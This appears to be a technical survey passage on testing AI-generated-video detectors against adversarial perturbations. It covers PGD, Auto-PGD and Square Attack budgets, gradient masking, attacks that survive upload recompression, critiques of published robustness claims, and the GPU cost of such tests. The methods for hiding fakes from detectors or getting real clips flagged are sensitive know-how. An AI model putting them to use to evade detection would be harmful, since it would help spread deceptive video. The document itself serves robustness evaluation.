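Tau-Anchor's results also depend on the generator and the training data. It flagged 59.0% of clips from LTX-Video, one of the eight generators, before the attack and 40.1% after an attack of 2 gray levels. A version trained on GenVidBench, whose generators date from 2023, had a clean AUROC of 0.791 on CivicBench instead of 0.941. On a test set that includes clips from recent closed models such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, that version flagged 38.0% of fakes before the attack and 22.8% after an attack of 4 gray levels.

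### Margin and reach

Whether a clip keeps its label depends on two quantities. Its margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. The attack's reach is the furthest it can move the score towards the threshold within the budget. For a generated clip x, these are

margin = s(x) − τ

reach(ε) = max over x′ in the ball of (s(x) − s(x′))

A flagged clip stays flagged under every allowed perturbation exactly when its margin is at least as large as the reach. For a real clip, the margin and the reach both change sign, and the margin must be strictly larger because a score equal to τ counts as flagged. This condition applies the threshold test to the worst allowed clip, so it holds for any detector. But PGD may not find the worst clip, so the measured reach is a lower bound on the true reach.

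Suppose a detector gives a generated clip a score of 5 and the threshold is 2, so the margin is 3. If PGD at 1 gray level lowers the score to 4.5, the measured reach is 0.5. If the reach is proportional to the budget, it will be 2 at 4 gray levels, and the clip will stay flagged with a score of 3. The attack would need slightly more than 6 gray levels to hide the clip. Cakiroglu and colleagues call the margin divided by the reach at 1 gray level the break budget, which is 6 gray levels in this example.

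For the detectors built on Δ-CLIP, the measured reach grew almost in proportion to the budget. It was typically 3.8 to 4.4 times as large at 4 gray levels as at 1. The linear approximation behind FGSM predicts this pattern, because its estimated gain in loss is ε‖g‖₁. The result suggests that these detectors' scores are close to linear within such small balls. Other detectors may behave differently.

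The regularity lets a tester estimate results at larger budgets from a single attack. From the reach at 1 gray level, Cakiroglu and colleagues predicted that 25% of Tau-Anchor's attacked fakes would break at 4 gray levels, and 24% did. For framing, they predicted 14% and measured 15%. Across the detectors they compared, the predictions were within 11 percentage points of the measured results. An estimate based on a weak attack will overstate the detector's robustness. On AIGVDBench at 8 gray levels, predictions from the reach of a 30-step attack were correct for 82.1% of Tau-Anchor's clips, and every error was a clip that was predicted to survive but did not.

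Break budgets also make the differences between encoders easier to see. On CivicBench, the median break budget under evasion was 6.8 gray levels for Tau-Anchor and 0.08 for STREAM. The smallest change that an 8-bit frame can hold is 1 gray level, so even the weakest attack that can be stored exceeds STREAM's median. The median doesn't show how vulnerable the weakest clips are. A tenth of Tau-Anchor's attacked fakes had a break budget of 1.5 gray levels or less.

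On AIGVDBench, linear classifiers on the standard CLIP encoder and on the robust encoder Δ-CLIP had similar median margins, 0.019 and 0.022. The reach at 1 gray level was more than 100 times smaller for Δ-CLIP, at 0.0022 compared with 0.2962 for standard CLIP. Tau-Anchor's fine-tuning increased margin and reach about equally. Its median break budget stayed near 10 gray levels, and it mainly improved clean accuracy.

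### Was PGD strong enough?

This check is especially important for Tau-Anchor's figures because the detector is trained on one-step attacks, which can cause gradient masking, and Cakiroglu and colleagues tested it mainly with PGD. The other published detectors were tested with all three attacks on every attacked clip.

Auto-PGD ran on 196 of Tau-Anchor's attacked fakes at 4 gray levels. It broke one clip that PGD had missed, and that clip also broke at 2 gray levels. Square Attack ran on 20 generated and 20 real clips from CivicBench and broke none that PGD had missed. This small sample can't rule out a moderate weakness. If Square Attack could break one in ten of the clips that PGD missed, it would have about a 12% chance of failing on all 20 such clips.

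More checks on the two general benchmarks support the PGD results at small budgets. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 produced no new evasions at 4 gray levels and two more, out of 39 clips, at 8. Auto-PGD succeeded at a lower budget than PGD on 4 of 79 clips, all at 8 gray levels, and Square Attack did so on none. The PGD results at 8 gray levels therefore slightly overstate Tau-Anchor's robustness.

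With budgets of 16 and 32 gray levels, PGD hid 97% and 100% of the attacked AIGVDBench clips and 82% and 98% of those from GenVidBench. If the gradients had been useless, a larger budget would have helped much less. Together, these results make serious gradient masking unlikely, although the tests with 1,000 steps and large budgets did not include CivicBench clips.

A tester also has to keep the hardware fixed. Shahjahan and colleagues' detector labelled 5 of 100 CivicBench clips differently on two kinds of GPU. It multiplies copies of a noise signal together, which magnifies small rounding errors. All the PGD attacks that Cakiroglu and colleagues had saved gave the same outcome on both GPUs, so the difference in hardware does not explain why the detector failed.

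### What survives an upload

Platforms usually recompress uploaded video, which can remove part of a perturbation. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested successful attacks after re-encoding the video with H.264 at the default quality, and after a stronger conversion that reduced the height to 360 pixels and then scaled it back up.

| Successful attacks | Still succeed after default re-encode | Still succeed after 360-pixel conversion |
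|---|---|---|
| Evasion of STREAM | 74% | 45% |
| Framing on STREAM | 53% | 20% |
| Evasion of Tau-Anchor | 84% | 14% |

The default re-encode also changed STREAM's label for 19% of the unaltered generated clips, so compression may have caused some of the evasions that survived re-encoding.

An attacker who expects the 360-pixel conversion can include it in the search. Cakiroglu and colleagues did this with Square Attack, scoring every candidate after conversion. At 4 gray levels, the attack made STREAM label 38% of real clips as fake. Against Tau-Anchor, it hid none of 34 fakes and caused no additional real clips to be labeled fake. They did not run PGD through the conversion with a differentiable approximation of the codec, which might have done better than 1,000 random queries.

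### Why motion-vector detectors look robust

A video codec saves space by describing most frames as changes to earlier ones. It divides a frame into blocks and, for each block, looks for the most similar one in a reference frame, which here means the one with the smallest average absolute difference in pixel values. The motion vector records the offset between the two blocks.

The codec picks the match with the best score, so the motion vectors change only when another match scores better. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every vector the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This form of gradient masking can make the detector look robust to PGD.

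The motion vectors are unstable. If an attacker can change every pixel in both frames by up to ε, each pixel difference can change by up to 2ε, and so can each matching cost. The gap between two costs can then change by up to 4ε, so a vector is safe from the attack only when the best match beats the second-best by more than 4ε. If their costs are 2.0 and 2.2 gray levels, the gap is 0.2, far below the 4 gray levels needed at ε = 1.

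Real gaps are about this small, with a median between 0.15 and 0.34 gray levels in the videos that Cakiroglu and colleagues measured. At a budget of 1 gray level, this simple rule guaranteed only 5% to 11% of blocks. H.264 can also match blocks at positions between pixels, where it combines several pixel values. This can raise the gap needed for a guarantee from 4ε to 7.28ε.

Changing a motion vector does not necessarily change the detector's label, so the attacks have to show that the label changes too. Cakiroglu and colleagues used gradients through smooth approximations of the codec's motion search, such as a neural network that estimates motion. They also ran search-based attacks through the real codec, using only the detector's scores, because smooth approximations cannot reproduce the sudden jumps in the codec's motion search. They counted a clip as broken if any of these attacks succeeded.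 At 1 gray level, STREAM-MV's true-positive rate on CivicBench fell from 11.1% to 1.8%, and framing attacks made it flag 76.8% of real clips.

MV-MobileNet's robustness is harder to judge. On GenVidBench, it flagged 95.6% of unaltered fakes and 71.1% at a budget of 4 gray levels. On AIGVDBench, its detection rate fell from 56.9% to 5.1%. Its vectors may carry a stronger signal on GenVidBench, or the search may have missed adversarial examples there. The search used 1,000 queries per budget and no exact gradient, so the 71.1% is a much looser upper bound on the worst-case detection rate than the PGD results for Tau-Anchor.

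### An attack on separate branches

*CAM-VFD* (Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with three branches. A CLIP encoder extracts appearance features from 16 frames, VideoMAE extracts motion features from them, and MiDaS estimates depth. The detector then compares the appearance features with the motion and depth features to find contradictions.

They attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD on clips from CogVideo, one of the generators in GenVidBench. Before the attack, accuracy was 99.74%.

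| Attack | Budget in gray levels | Accuracy, appearance branch attacked | Accuracy, full model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 96.44% | 95.22% |
| FGSM | 4 | 91.32% | 88.94% |
| FGSM | 8 | 84.17% | 82.31% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 4 | 88.66% | 85.42% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8 | 79.43% | 77.68% |

Elkhodary and colleagues credit the detector's design. They argue that an attack on the appearance branch leaves the detector with two intact sources of evidence, VideoMAE and MiDaS. This can hold only if the attack alters just the copy of the frames that goes to CLIP. An uploader can't do that, because all three branches read the same video.

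The attack in the full-model column is closer to a real one. Elkhodary and colleagues say they perturbed all the branches, but they do not specify whether all three received the same altered frames. Separate perturbations for each branch would not correspond to any single video. The paper also gives no step size and does not explain how gradients passed through each branch's preprocessing, so readers cannot tell whether PGD had a usable gradient from the motion and depth branches.

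An accuracy of 77.68% at 8 gray levels would be surprisingly high for this detector, because its three main networks are standard pre-trained models with fixed weights and its training included no attacks. On GenVidBench clips from other generators, the undefended CLIP probe's true-positive rate fell from 98.9% to zero at only 2 gray levels. Combining three kinds of evidence may make the detector more robust, but an attack with missing gradients would also leave its accuracy high.

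A tester could settle this by attacking one shared set of frames and recording the gradient from each branch separately. Running the attack with more steps and larger budgets would show whether the 20-step attack had converged. GenVidBench's CogVideo clips are all generated, so the table appears to cover only evasion, and not how easily an attacker could get a real clip classified as generated.

### An attack on embeddings

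*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a training method that aims to make a detector work on videos from generators it has not seen. During training, FORGE finds and perturbs embeddings that reveal which generator made a video but matter less for separating real from fake, so the detector has to learn signs of generation that do not depend on them.

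They also tested FORGE with FGSM and PGD, but perturbed the token embeddings instead of the pixels. The encoder produces many token embeddings for each clip, each describing a small part of the video. The attacks were meant to make fakes look real, with ε = 0.01 in embedding units. The table gives the average F1 score over 29 test sets. F1 combines precision with recall (the true-positive rate).

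| Detector | Clean F1 | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.249 |
| UNITE, a published video detector | 0.873 | 0.213 | 0.182 |
| FORGE | 0.926 | 0.583 | 0.501 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that FORGE is robust both to ordinary image damage, such as cropping and missing frames, and to attacks that use the detector's gradients. FORGE scored higher than CLIP under both attacks, and the two detectors use the same kind of encoder, so the comparison supports a limited version of this claim.

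But this attack does not show how robust FORGE is to changes in a video. PGD needed neither pixel gradients nor a video that would produce the altered embeddings, and such a video might not exist within any small pixel budget. A pixel attack might also move the embeddings much further than 0.01, because an encoder can greatly amplify small changes. The 0.01 budget therefore has no equivalent in gray levels. Zhou and colleagues do not state which norm limited the perturbation or how many steps PGD took.

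The comparison with UNITE is even weaker because different encoders can produce embeddings of different sizes, so a change of 0.01 may be large for one detector and small for another. FORGE also had an advantage over both alternatives because it had trained on perturbed embeddings, although those perturbations targeted the generator's identity.

If the detector raised no false alarms, an F1 of 0.501 would mean that it flagged only about 33% of the fakes, not half. A detector that flagged every clip would score 0.667 on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake clips. The PGD result for FORGE is better than those of the two alternatives, but it is still a large loss of detection.

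## What PGD costs on a large video detector and how to reduce it

Cakiroglu and colleagues used about 450 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to score CivicBench with all their detectors. They used about 4,300 to run attacks on it, though the attacks covered only 410 of the 13,432 clips for Tau-Anchor and at most 149 for most other detectors. PGD takes so much computing time because it runs the detector hundreds of times on each clip.

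### Counting forward passes

A forward pass, one run of the detector from frames to score, is a convenient unit of compute. A gradient needs a forward pass and a backward pass. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because each layer computes one gradient for its input and another for its weights. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) derives this factor for convolutional networks by counting multiplications. An attack keeps the weights fixed and needs only the input gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and the whole gradient takes about as much as two.

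For a transformer, computing the gradient with respect to the input takes slightly more compute than two forward passes. *The dark side of the forces* (2024), a study of neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, explains why. Most layers multiply features by fixed weights, so the backward pass can skip the gradient for the weights. Attention multiplies features by other features, so the backward pass needs the gradients for both. The backward pass therefore takes as much compute as one to two forward passes, and the complete gradient, which also requires a forward pass, takes as much as two to three.

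FGSM needs one gradient and one more forward pass to check the result. For PGD, the total time is roughly

2 × steps × runs × budgets × clips × detectors × time per forward pass

Testing both evasion and framing does not double the cost per clip, because a generated clip needs only the first and a real clip only the second. It does require a second set of clips. With the settings from CivicBench, the attacks cost this much for each clip and budget:

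| Attack | Settings | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient and a final check | 3 |
| PGD | 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD | 5 runs of 100 steps | 1,000 |
| Square Attack | 1,000 queries | 1,000 |

Testing a clip that withstands PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack takes 2,200 forward passes per budget, 11 times as many as PGD alone. Checking the saved 8-bit clip every ten steps adds ten passes to a PGD run, because PGD computes its gradients on the unrounded copy.

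### From forward passes to GPU hours

Cakiroglu and colleagues, using A100 and V100 GPUs, report that scoring an 11-frame clip takes about 0.8 seconds, including decoding. At that speed, a 100-step PGD attack, counted as 200 forward passes, would take 160 seconds per clip. Attacking all 13,432 clips would take about 600 GPU hours for one detector and one perturbation budget, and almost 20,000 for eleven detectors and three budgets.

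These totals are calculated rather than measured, and they are probably too high. An attack decodes the clip once and reuses the frames, so most passes should take less than 0.8 seconds. If decoding took 0.6 of the 0.8 seconds, the 600 hours would shrink to about 150. The easiest way to get a usable figure is to time ten PGD steps on the actual detector.

Training can take much less compute than testing. Tau-Anchor trained in about half an hour on one A100 because training used one-step attacks and only two frames per clip. By the same arithmetic, a single 100-step attack on its 410 test clips takes up to 18 hours per budget. The project used about 19,600 GPU hours, including work on general benchmarks and failed or cancelled runs, and most of that time went to attacks.

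Smaller detectors are faster. Zhou and colleagues measured FORGE, which reads 8 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, at 8.99 clips per second. At that rate, 200 passes over 13,432 clips would take about 83 GPU hours. Throughput also depends on the hardware and on how many clips the GPU processes together, so detector size is not the only reason for the gap between 83 and 600 hours.

A detector built on a video-language model, which answers questions about a video in words, can take far more computation. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. With 7 billion parameters and 2,000 video tokens, one forward pass takes about 28 trillion operations, roughly 80 times as many as a small 12-layer video encoder reading 16 frames. If the detector's verdict is one word, the attack still needs only one forward pass per score, because the tester can compare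 the logits for "real" and "generated". If the model writes an explanation first, every extra word adds computation, and the gradient can't pass through the choice of each word.

### Why an attack needs more memory than scoring

Attacking a clip takes more GPU memory than scoring it, because backpropagation reuses many of the layer outputs, called activations, that scoring can discard once the next layer has used them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that the forward pass stores the input to each operation and the backward pass evaluates the derivatives at those stored values. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes that activation memory grows with depth, width and batch size. A GPU that can score 32 clips together may therefore have room to attack only a few.

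Attention can make memory grow even faster with the length of the clip. A transformer divides a video into tokens, and each attention head computes a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens. Suppose an encoder reads 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and makes one token from each block of 16 by 16 pixels across 2 frames. The clip then has 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. If each token attends to every token in the clip, each matrix has 1,568², or about 2.46 million, entries. With 12 layers, 12 heads and 2 bytes per entry, the matrices take about 0.7 GB per clip.

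Doubling the number of frames doubles the tokens and quadruples this memory. The table assumes a feature width of 768 and counts the multiplications in each layer:

| Frames | Tokens | Attention matrices | Forward pass, relative to 16 frames | Gradient, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,568 | 0.7 GB | 1 | 2.3 |
| 32 | 3,136 | 2.8 GB | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 6,272 | 11.3 GB | 7.0 | 2.6 |
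| 128 | 12,544 | 45.3 GB | 22 | 2.7 |

At 128 frames, the attention matrices alone exceed the 40 GB of memory on the A100s used for CivicBench. The other activations grow only in proportion to the number of tokens. At 16 frames, storing 768 features for each of the 1,568 tokens takes 2.4 MB. If every layer keeps 15 times that much, these activations add about 0.4 GB at 16 frames and 3.5 GB at 128.

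### Fitting the gradient into memory

Memory-saving attention, such as FlashAttention, computes the attention matrices in small blocks and recomputes each block during the backward pass, so it never stores the full matrices. The number of operations still grows with the square of the number of tokens. The gradient is mathematically the same, but some implementations add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits and occasionally flip the sign of an entry close to zero.

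Gradient checkpointing applies the same idea to whole layers. The forward pass keeps only the features that enter each layer, and the backward pass recomputes everything inside the layer. In the 16-frame example, activation memory falls from about 1.1 GB to 0.12 GB. Recomputing the layers adds one forward pass, so a gradient takes about three passes instead of two. Checkpointing is worthwhile only if the gradient would not otherwise fit in memory, or if the freed memory allows batches large enough to use the GPU better.

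Detectors that encode each frame separately, such as Tau-Anchor, allow a simpler method. The tester can compute the exact gradient for the clip one frame at a time:

1. Run the encoder on all the current frames without storing activations, and keep the embeddings.
2. Compute the score and its gradient with respect to each embedding.
3. Run the encoder again on one frame, this time storing activations, and backpropagate that frame's embedding gradient to its pixels.
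4. Repeat the third step for the other frames, then update all 11 together.

By the chain rule, the pixel gradient for frame t is Jₜᵀ · ∂s/∂eₜ, where s is the score, eₜ is the frame's embedding and Jₜ contains the derivatives of that embedding with respect to the pixels. The term ∂s/∂eₜ includes the influence of the other frames, which attacking each frame as a separate image would ignore. Each gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

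The frame-by-frame method reduces the memory for Tau-Anchor's attention matrices from 3.75 GB for all 11 frames to 0.34 GB for one. These figures assume 577 tokens per frame, 32 layers, 16 heads per layer and 2 bytes per entry. If the same encoder used attention across all the frames at once, the matrices would take about 41 GB. A detector with attention across time can't use the frame-by-frame method and needs checkpointing or memory-saving attention instead.

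### Avoiding unnecessary steps

Several changes reduce the compute PGD needs without weakening the attack. The first is to switch off gradients for the weights. Attack code that leaves them on may calculate them at every step and throw them away, which raises the compute per step from the equivalent of about two forward passes to three.

The attack can skip clips that the detector already misclassifies. Tau-Anchor flags about 8,400 of the 10,800 generated clips and, at a 5% false-alarm rate, leaves about 2,500 real clips unflagged. Attacking only these correctly classified clips would reduce the estimate for a full run from 600 to about 490 GPU hours. The saving is larger for a detector that flags few generated clips.

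Stopping PGD at the first success saves the most computation on weak detectors. When Doldo and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained image classifiers, successful PGD attacks needed a median of two or three steps, and the highest average for any model was eight. A tester who attacks clips in batches has to replace each clip once the attack on it succeeds. Otherwise, the GPU keeps computing gradients for finished clips until the last attack in the batch ends.

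Stopping an attack early makes it harder to correct the threshold later. Cakiroglu and colleagues replaced 131 title cards and duplicate real clips after running their attacks, which moved every detector's threshold. Some attacks had stopped at a score between the old and new thresholds, so it was unclear whether they would have succeeded at the new one. The researchers counted these attacks as failures for every detector except Tau-Anchor, which makes the evasion results for four detectors upper bounds. Continuing each attack until the score is some distance past the threshold would reduce this risk. The team's framing attacks did continue further, because they used the stricter threshold for 1% false alarms as the target.

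The order of the budgets also affects how much compute the attack takes. Starting with the smallest budget works well on a weak detector, because few clips are left for the larger ones, but it takes a lot of compute on a robust detector, because most clips withstand a full run at every budget. About 94% of Tau-Anchor's attacked fakes withstood 1 gray level, 86% withstood 2 and 75% withstood 4, for an average of 2.55 full runs per clip.

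If the tester starts at 4 gray levels and tries smaller budgets only on clips that broke, each clip needs at most one full-length run. The average for Tau-Anchor would fall to 0.94 full runs per clip, plus the shorter successful runs. This assumes that clips that withstand PGD at 4 gray levels would also withstand it at 1 and 2. That is true of clips that are actually robust at 4, but PGD can miss an adversarial example at 4 that it would have found at 1. The measured robustness at the smaller budgets may therefore be slightly too high, which a spot check at 1 gray level can reveal.

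### Cycle detection

Stopping PGD as soon as it succeeds saves no steps on clips it cannot break, and these clips use most of the steps. Doldo and colleagues shortened the runs on such clips by detecting when PGD had begun to cycle and stopping the attack. This works only with a fixed step size, no momentum and deterministic gradients.

The method stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of each perturbation and compares it with the earlier ones. Copying the whole perturbation from the GPU to compute the hash would be slow, so the method multiplies the perturbation by a fixed list of random numbers, adds up the products, and hashes the sum.

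They tested the method with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Both versions of PGD stopped at the first success, so the table shows the additional saving from cycle detection:

| Dataset and model | Steps without it, millions | Steps with it, millions | Fewer steps | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 29.4 | 2.6 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 27.6 | 16.1 | 41.7% | 40.4% |
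| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.7% | −1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 6.0 | 0.2 | 96.4% | 93.2% |

Cycle detection did not change robust accuracy for any of the 12 models. In the worst case, PGD rarely repeated a perturbation within 1,000 steps, and checking for repeats made the run about 2% slower. For Swin-L, running 1,000 steps on every correctly classified image would have taken about 39 million steps in total. Stopping each attack once it succeeded avoided a quarter of these steps, and cycle detection avoided most of the rest.

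The method saves less computation when the limit is 100 steps, as in CivicBench. On Swin-L, when an image withstood the attack, the attack ran for a median of 79 steps before the method stopped it, so stopping early saves little of a 100-step run. Doldo and colleagues report reductions of 20–60% in several cases at this limit.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used a fixed step size and deterministic inference, so their PGD attacks meet the basic conditions for cycling. Their runs may not actually cycle, though, because the experiments with cycle detection covered only image classifiers. A run cycles only if all 8.65 million pixel values in the clip return to their values at an earlier step. Small rounding differences between steps, or a defence that adds random noise, can prevent this. Cycle detection then saves no computation, but it doesn't change the result unless two different perturbations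 have the same hash.

### Attacking a sample

Attacking fewer clips leaves the attack on each one as strong as before and makes the estimate less precise. If a share p of n randomly chosen clips withstands the attack, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Tau-Anchor at 4 gray levels, 75% of 225 attacked fakes stayed flagged, with a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. Multiplying that margin by the clean true-positive rate of 77.9% gives a margin of 4.4 points for the true-positive rate under attack, which agrees with the published interval of 54.0% to 62.7%. Halving the margin would require four times as many clips, so attacking only a sample of clips is usually the most efficient way to save compute in a first test.

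The formula fails when the attack succeeds on every clip. Cakiroglu and colleagues report an evasion interval of 0% to 0% for several detectors because they estimated it by repeatedly resampling the attacked clips, none of which had withstood the attack. If the attack succeeds on 80 out of 80 clips, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar clips that could withstand it is about 3.7%. With 16 clips, the smallest evasion sample in the study, the limit is about 17%.

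A sample also has to be representative of the clips that the final figure covers. Cakiroglu's team attacked about 28 flagged clips from each generator, although Tau-Anchor flags far more clips from some generators than from others. Weighting each generator's results by its number of flagged clips raised Tau-Anchor's true-positive rate at 4 gray levels from 58.5% to 60.4%. Clips cut from the same source video tend to behave alike, so 100 clips from 20 videos contain less information than 100 clips from 100 videos. Resampling whole videos instead of clips accounts for this.

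Comparing two detectors takes fewer clips if the tester attacks both on the same clips. Tau-Anchor and the version with the loss of Mądry and colleagues were tested on the same 179 attacked fakes, and they differed by 10.6 ± 5.0 percentage points at 4 gray levels. Separate samples of that size would have widened the interval to about ±9 points, barely narrow enough to show which detector was better.

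### Savings that make the result less reliable

Predicting results at larger budgets from an attack at 1 gray level cuts the compute for a three-budget test by about two thirds. The prediction works only if the reach grows in proportion to the budget, as it did for the detectors built on Δ-CLIP. The attack at 1 gray level must run all its steps, because stopping once it succeeds would underestimate the reach. On a new detector, a tester should attack a small sample at 4 gray levels to check the prediction before relying on it.

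Running PGD for fewer steps reduces its computation time proportionally, but the attack may stop before it finds the strongest perturbation it could reach. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used only four steps in some attacks on video models to save computation. Each step changed a pixel by 2 gray levels, so a pixel could reach the budget of 8 only if all four steps moved it in the same direction.

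Using FGSM alone reduces the compute most, from 200 forward passes per clip to about 3. At 0.8 seconds per pass, attacking all of CivicBench takes 9 GPU hours instead of 600. FGSM is also a weaker attack. In the embedding attacks by Zhou and colleagues, it lowered the CLIP detector's F1 score by only about 60% as much as PGD did. It is still a reasonable way to find weak detectors quickly. Its successes are valid adversarial examples, so PGD only needs to attack the remaining clips.

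Attacking fewer frames also takes less computation when the detector encodes frames separately, because the tester can reuse the embeddings of the unchanged frames after the first pass. An attack on 3 of 11 frames takes about a quarter of the computation. However, such attacks rarely fooled Tau-Anchor even at 32 gray levels, and they do not show how a detector would respond to a small change in every frame.

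Another way to save compute is to attack the video encoder without running the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues changed the pixels to push the encoder's embeddings away from their original values and to make the embeddings of successive frames less consistent. The same attacked clip can then be used as a transfer attack against any full model that uses that encoder.

They tested it on models that locate actions in a video, using a budget of 8 gray levels and computing the attack on an encoder called VideoMAE. For three models that used fixed VideoMAE features, mean average precision fell from about 50% to below 0.5%. The attack was slightly weaker against AdaTAD, which had fine-tuned VideoMAE, but still reduced its precision from 53.2% to 4.1%.

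The attack also worked on video-language models, but less completely. When computed only on VideoLLaVA's encoder, it changed an average of 42% of the model's correct answers across 20 kinds of question. Using only the encoder saves the computation of running the language model at every step, but an attack on the full model might have changed the answers that stayed correct.

A large shift in a generated-video detector's embedding may not change its score much. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that even when PGD targeted the score directly, the total shift in the embedding was six to seven times as long as the part that affected the score. An attack that maximizes any shift in the embedding can therefore use most of its budget on changes that don't affect the score. Perturbing the embeddings directly, as Zhou and colleagues did, takes even less compute because it skips the encoder, but it doesn't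 test changes to the video.

### A plan for 100 GPU hours

Suppose a tester has 100 GPU hours for one detector on CivicBench and wants results for evasion and framing at 1, 2 and 4 gray levels. The plan below uses 0.8 seconds per forward pass and 1.6 seconds per gradient, which are probably high for a detector like Tau-Anchor. At those speeds, a 100-step run with a check of the saved clip every ten steps takes 168 seconds.

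| Stage | Clips | Time per clip | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all clips and set the threshold | 13,432 | 0.8 s | 3.0 |
| Trial PGD attacks at 1 and 32 gray levels | 20 | 336 s | 1.9 |
| PGD at 4 gray levels, then at 2 and 1 on clips that break | 600 | 235 s | 39.2 |
| Continue PGD to 1,000 steps at 4 gray levels | 40 | 1,512 s | 16.8 |
| Auto-PGD, 5 runs of 100 steps, at 4 gray levels | 40 | 840 s | 9.3 |
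| Square Attack, 1,000 queries, at 4 gray levels | 40 | 800 s | 8.9 |
| PGD at 1 gray level on clips that withstood 4 | 40 | 168 s | 1.9 |
| Reserve | – | – | 19.0 |

The trial uses ten flagged fakes and ten unflagged real clips. If PGD fails on many of them at 32 gray levels, the tester should check for gradient masking before continuing. If it succeeds on nearly all of them at 1 gray level, the main attack should start there instead of at 4. If most clips are misclassified by the first check, attacking all 600 would take about 3 hours, and the larger budgets would add almost no work.

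The main attack covers 300 flagged fakes and 300 unflagged real clips, chosen at random. The planned time per clip allows for one full run that fails and two successful runs of 20 steps each. If 75% of the fakes withstand pixel changes of up to 4 gray levels, the confidence interval is about 5 percentage points either way. Cycle detection could shorten the failed runs, but the planned time doesn't include that saving.

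The last four attacks use the same 40 clips, 20 fake and 20 real, chosen at random from those that withstood PGD at 4 gray levels. If the attacks break none of the 20 fakes, up to 14% of the surviving fakes could still be vulnerable to them. If they break four, the estimated share of fakes that withstand 4 gray levels falls from 75% to 60%. The tester could then use the reserve to run Auto-PGD on about 80 more survivors and correct the estimate more precisely.

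A tester with only 10 GPU hours could score all the real clips and 1,000 randomly chosen generated ones in under an hour. Attacking 75 clips in each direction at 4 gray levels would take up to 7 hours and give an interval of about ±10 points for the fakes. The remaining time would allow 1,000-step runs on five clips that survived the attack, which is enough to notice if the search stopped far too early but not to measure a small shortfall.
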